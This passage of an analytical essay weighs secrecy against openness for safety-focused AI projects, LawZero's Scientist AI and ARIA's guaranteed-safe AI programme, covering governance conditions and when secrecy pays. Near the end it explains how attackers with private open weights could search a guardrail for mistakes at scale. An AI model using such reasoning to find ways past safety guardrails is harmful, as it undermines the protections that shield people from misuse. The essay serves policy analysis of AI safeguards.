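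Confining the model so that it stays narrow makes it less worth stealing, but doesn't prevent anyone from copying its training method. Another laboratory could run Dalrymple and colleagues' training loop on its own general model, which would keep its other knowledge. The loop also needs general language models for indexing and translation. Dalrymple and colleagues put the indexing system at ASL-3, a level that the AI company Anthropic defined for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited degree. To build the confined prover, developers would therefore need a fairly dangerous system that isn't confined in this way.

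### The conditions on the British award

Developers would also have to keep the method secret to prevent copying. ARIA planned for this in its machine-learning award, which it later cancelled.

ARIA's April 2025 call excluded companies and ruled out universities as direct hosts, because ARIA didn't expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. Applicants could propose a British trust, charitable foundation or other non-profit, but they had to explain how they would make its non-profit status as permanent as possible.

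The organisation needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing its technology served humanity. That technology included algorithms and code as well as finished models. It also needed a process for reviewing each decision to publish a paper, license a product, or share model access or weights, even with another team in the same programme. A separate group of ARIA-funded researchers would look for weaknesses in that process.

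ARIA's June 2025 call required a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights or "concrete algorithmic ideas", and suggested measures from a report by the research organisation RAND. Ideas are much harder to protect than weights, because an employee can't memorise billions of numbers but can easily remember a training trick and use it in their next job.

ARIA became less prescriptive about intellectual property over time. In its earlier *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, ARIA expected the organisation to protect most patentable inventions as trade secrets, which makes sense for containment because patent applications normally become public. It also expected much of the research to stay private by default, although it encouraged the organisation to share information about safety and compatibility with partners abroad. The later calls let applicants propose their own terms.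 Applicants had to explain when they would patent an invention, keep it secret or release it openly, and how they would stop a spin-off or an exclusive licence from diverting it from the original mission.

Meeting these conditions would have taken a lot of work. Applicants had up to 40 pages for the organisational questions but only 10 for the technical ones. Foreign staff would have had to move to Britain, and researchers who wanted to publish might have gone elsewhere.

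Capability advances could also have spread if an AI company set up an affiliated non-profit to receive the award, because the two could still share staff and license technology to each other. ARIA even suggested that such a company would benefit by expanding the market for its AI. Researchers who worked for both would have found it hard to keep what they learned at one from influencing their work at the other.

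ARIA never chose a winner, so nobody knows how well these rules would have worked. Their stated purpose was mainly to prevent misuse and uncontrolled proliferation, rather than to avoid helping ordinary agents.

### What LawZero has said about publishing

LawZero doesn't appear to have a public policy on releasing code or trained weights. At its launch, it said that people should develop AI as a "global public good" and that being a non-profit would insulate it from commercial and government pressure. It presents its papers openly on its *Research* page, and its July 2026 announcement of its main theoretical paper offers readers the full argument, the proofs and the proposed experiments. But LawZero doesn't explain on either page what it would do with a powerful Predictor.

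Bengio seems to regard the question of how to share LawZero's work as open. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he listed it among the organization's "difficult decisions", along with how to keep the work from becoming "a tool of domination". He expects a new board, chaired by Nike Foundation founder Maria Eitel, to help keep the mission grounded in democratic values. He said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that open weights speed up safety research, including his own group's, and help distribute power, but that nobody can stop bad actors from using open-weight models, because those actors can delete the code that makes the models safe.

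His near-term plans lean towards openness. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that LawZero would soon "put out" its contextualisation pipeline, the software that sorts text into facts and claims. He didn't say whether that meant publishing the code. He still hoped that a proof of concept would persuade companies to pay for a full-scale model.

This strategy only works if the leading laboratories copy LawZero. Bengio tries to persuade them that they would benefit, because he expects Scientist AI to reason better than current models and cope better with unfamiliar situations. If he is right, a company could also build a stronger ordinary agent by adopting the structured reasoning but still rewarding its model for the consequences of its actions.

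He also sees another possible route, in which a coalition of democratic countries develops safe AI and perhaps overtakes the current leaders. He suggested that access to more reliable AI would give those countries bargaining power. They could hardly use it that way if the method were already public, so this route probably needs more secrecy than the first.

### Choosing what to build first

Postponing some of the research avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to hide an advance that hasn't been made yet. A guaranteed-safe project could start with specifications, auditing tools and conservative bounds, and wait for frontier laboratories to improve theorem provers. LawZero could start by testing whether the meaning of "X is true" drifts, and work on a better Explainer later.

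LawZero's order of work partly follows this pattern, though for other reasons. Bengio puts the guardrail first because companies can add it to their existing systems. He thinks they are too busy competing to give much attention to a new way of training AI. A guardrail made by fine-tuning an open-weight model probably gives ordinary developers little they don't already have. Bengio is also content to wait for companies and universities to solve continual learning, which would let a model keep updating its weights with new information after training. He expects their solutions to work for Scientist AI too.

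The later stages are riskier. LawZero wants to build an agentic version of Scientist AI, which Bengio thinks may take years. By then its research would be directly about making agents work, and most of it would be useful to other developers.

Some of the early research is also hard to separate from capability research. To find out whether meanings drift, LawZero needs a trained Predictor with an Explainer good enough to propose hidden facts. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. Their small size limits what a thief could do with them. But if the Scientist AI version proved more capable, a large laboratory might try the method because of that result alone.

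ARIA warned in its April 2025 call that the four machine-learning objectives were interdependent and that teams should not tackle them "in isolation nor in sequence". The machine-learning team was also supposed to approve the requirements for the programme's software in May 2026 and maintain the code once it was finished. Without that team, the engineers have to guess more about what future AI systems will need. If they guess wrong, they may have to rebuild the tools just when a suitable prover arrives.

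### What secrecy protects

Other laboratories often catch up quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek announced models of comparable ability, even though OpenAI kept its model closed. OpenAI and Anthropic moved well ahead within months, and DeepSeek soon came close again with an update. Theorem provers from several teams also reached similar levels at about the same time.

But many laboratories were trying to make all of these advances, so these cases don't show how long a laboratory would take to find something it wasn't looking for. Nobody can count the ideas that remain secret, either. A laboratory that wanted something like the Explainer could also start from the published papers on GFlowNets and language models, so LawZero could hide only its improvements on them.

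The earlier illustration in months can also show when secrecy is worthwhile. Suppose secrecy stops ordinary agents from using an advance until someone else discovers it, but also reduces by 0.15 the share of the time that the safer design can use, because fewer outsiders find mistakes or contribute improvements.

| | Theorem prover | Modelling language |
|---|---|---|
| Others would build it after | 6 months | 36 months |
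| Safer design's gain on the default path if published | 1.8 months | 14.4 months |
| Safer design's gain on the default path if secret | 4.5 months | 12.6 months |

Secrecy helps when the share of an advance that ordinary agents could have used is larger than the 0.15 that the safer design loses. That share is 0.6 for the prover and 0.1 for the modelling language, so secrecy helps with the prover but is counterproductive for the language. The time until someone else makes the discovery affects only the size of the benefit or harm. If that time is a few weeks, keeping even a very useful advance secret isn't worth the cost of a secure building.

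People who think faster AI progress is harmful in itself should favour more secrecy. If having ordinary agents arrive a month sooner does more than half as much harm as a month of relative gain does good, even the modelling language is worth keeping secret. All of this assumes that the secret doesn't leak. If a team's method leaks early, the team has already lost some of the outside help and gets only part of the protection.

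### Trust and irreversible releases

The best argument for openness is that people shouldn't have to take safety claims on trust. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists outside oversight, faster progress and less centralised control among the benefits of releasing models. The research institute Ai2 argues in *Who gets to understand AI* that researchers also need the data, code, intermediate versions and training process to check a developer's safety claims. It releases this material for its own Olmo models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), one of Bengio's publications, makes a similar case for openness about research methods and evaluations.

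This argument is especially strong for Scientist AI, because its safety case depends on how developers train the Predictor. Nobody can tell from a model's answers whether its developers chose between saved versions of the model based on the consequences of those answers. LawZero would have to either let outsiders examine its training records or ask for the kind of trust that it thinks people shouldn't place in other laboratories.

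The best argument for containment is that a developer can publish a secret later but can't take back a release. The largest laboratories also have far more computing power than LawZero, so they might get more out of a published method. Releasing weights would also let attackers search their own copy for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful request in 10,000 and the errors are independent. An attacker who can make only 100 attempts before LawZero closes the account has about a 1% chance of finding a mistake. With a private copy and 50,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

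For guaranteed-safe AI, the conflict between secrecy and public scrutiny is fairly mild. Developers can keep the prover secret because nobody has to trust it. The world model and the specification need public scrutiny, but the methods for auditing and bounding them would do little to make ordinary agents more capable.

Scientist AI has no such division, because the training of the Predictor and the Explainer is both what outsiders most need to inspect and what other laboratories would most like to copy. LawZero could publish its tests and small models, keep the weights of a strong Predictor private, and let a few independent auditors examine how it trained that Predictor. This might satisfy a regulator, but a company that LawZero had persuaded to train its own Scientist AI would still need the full training method.
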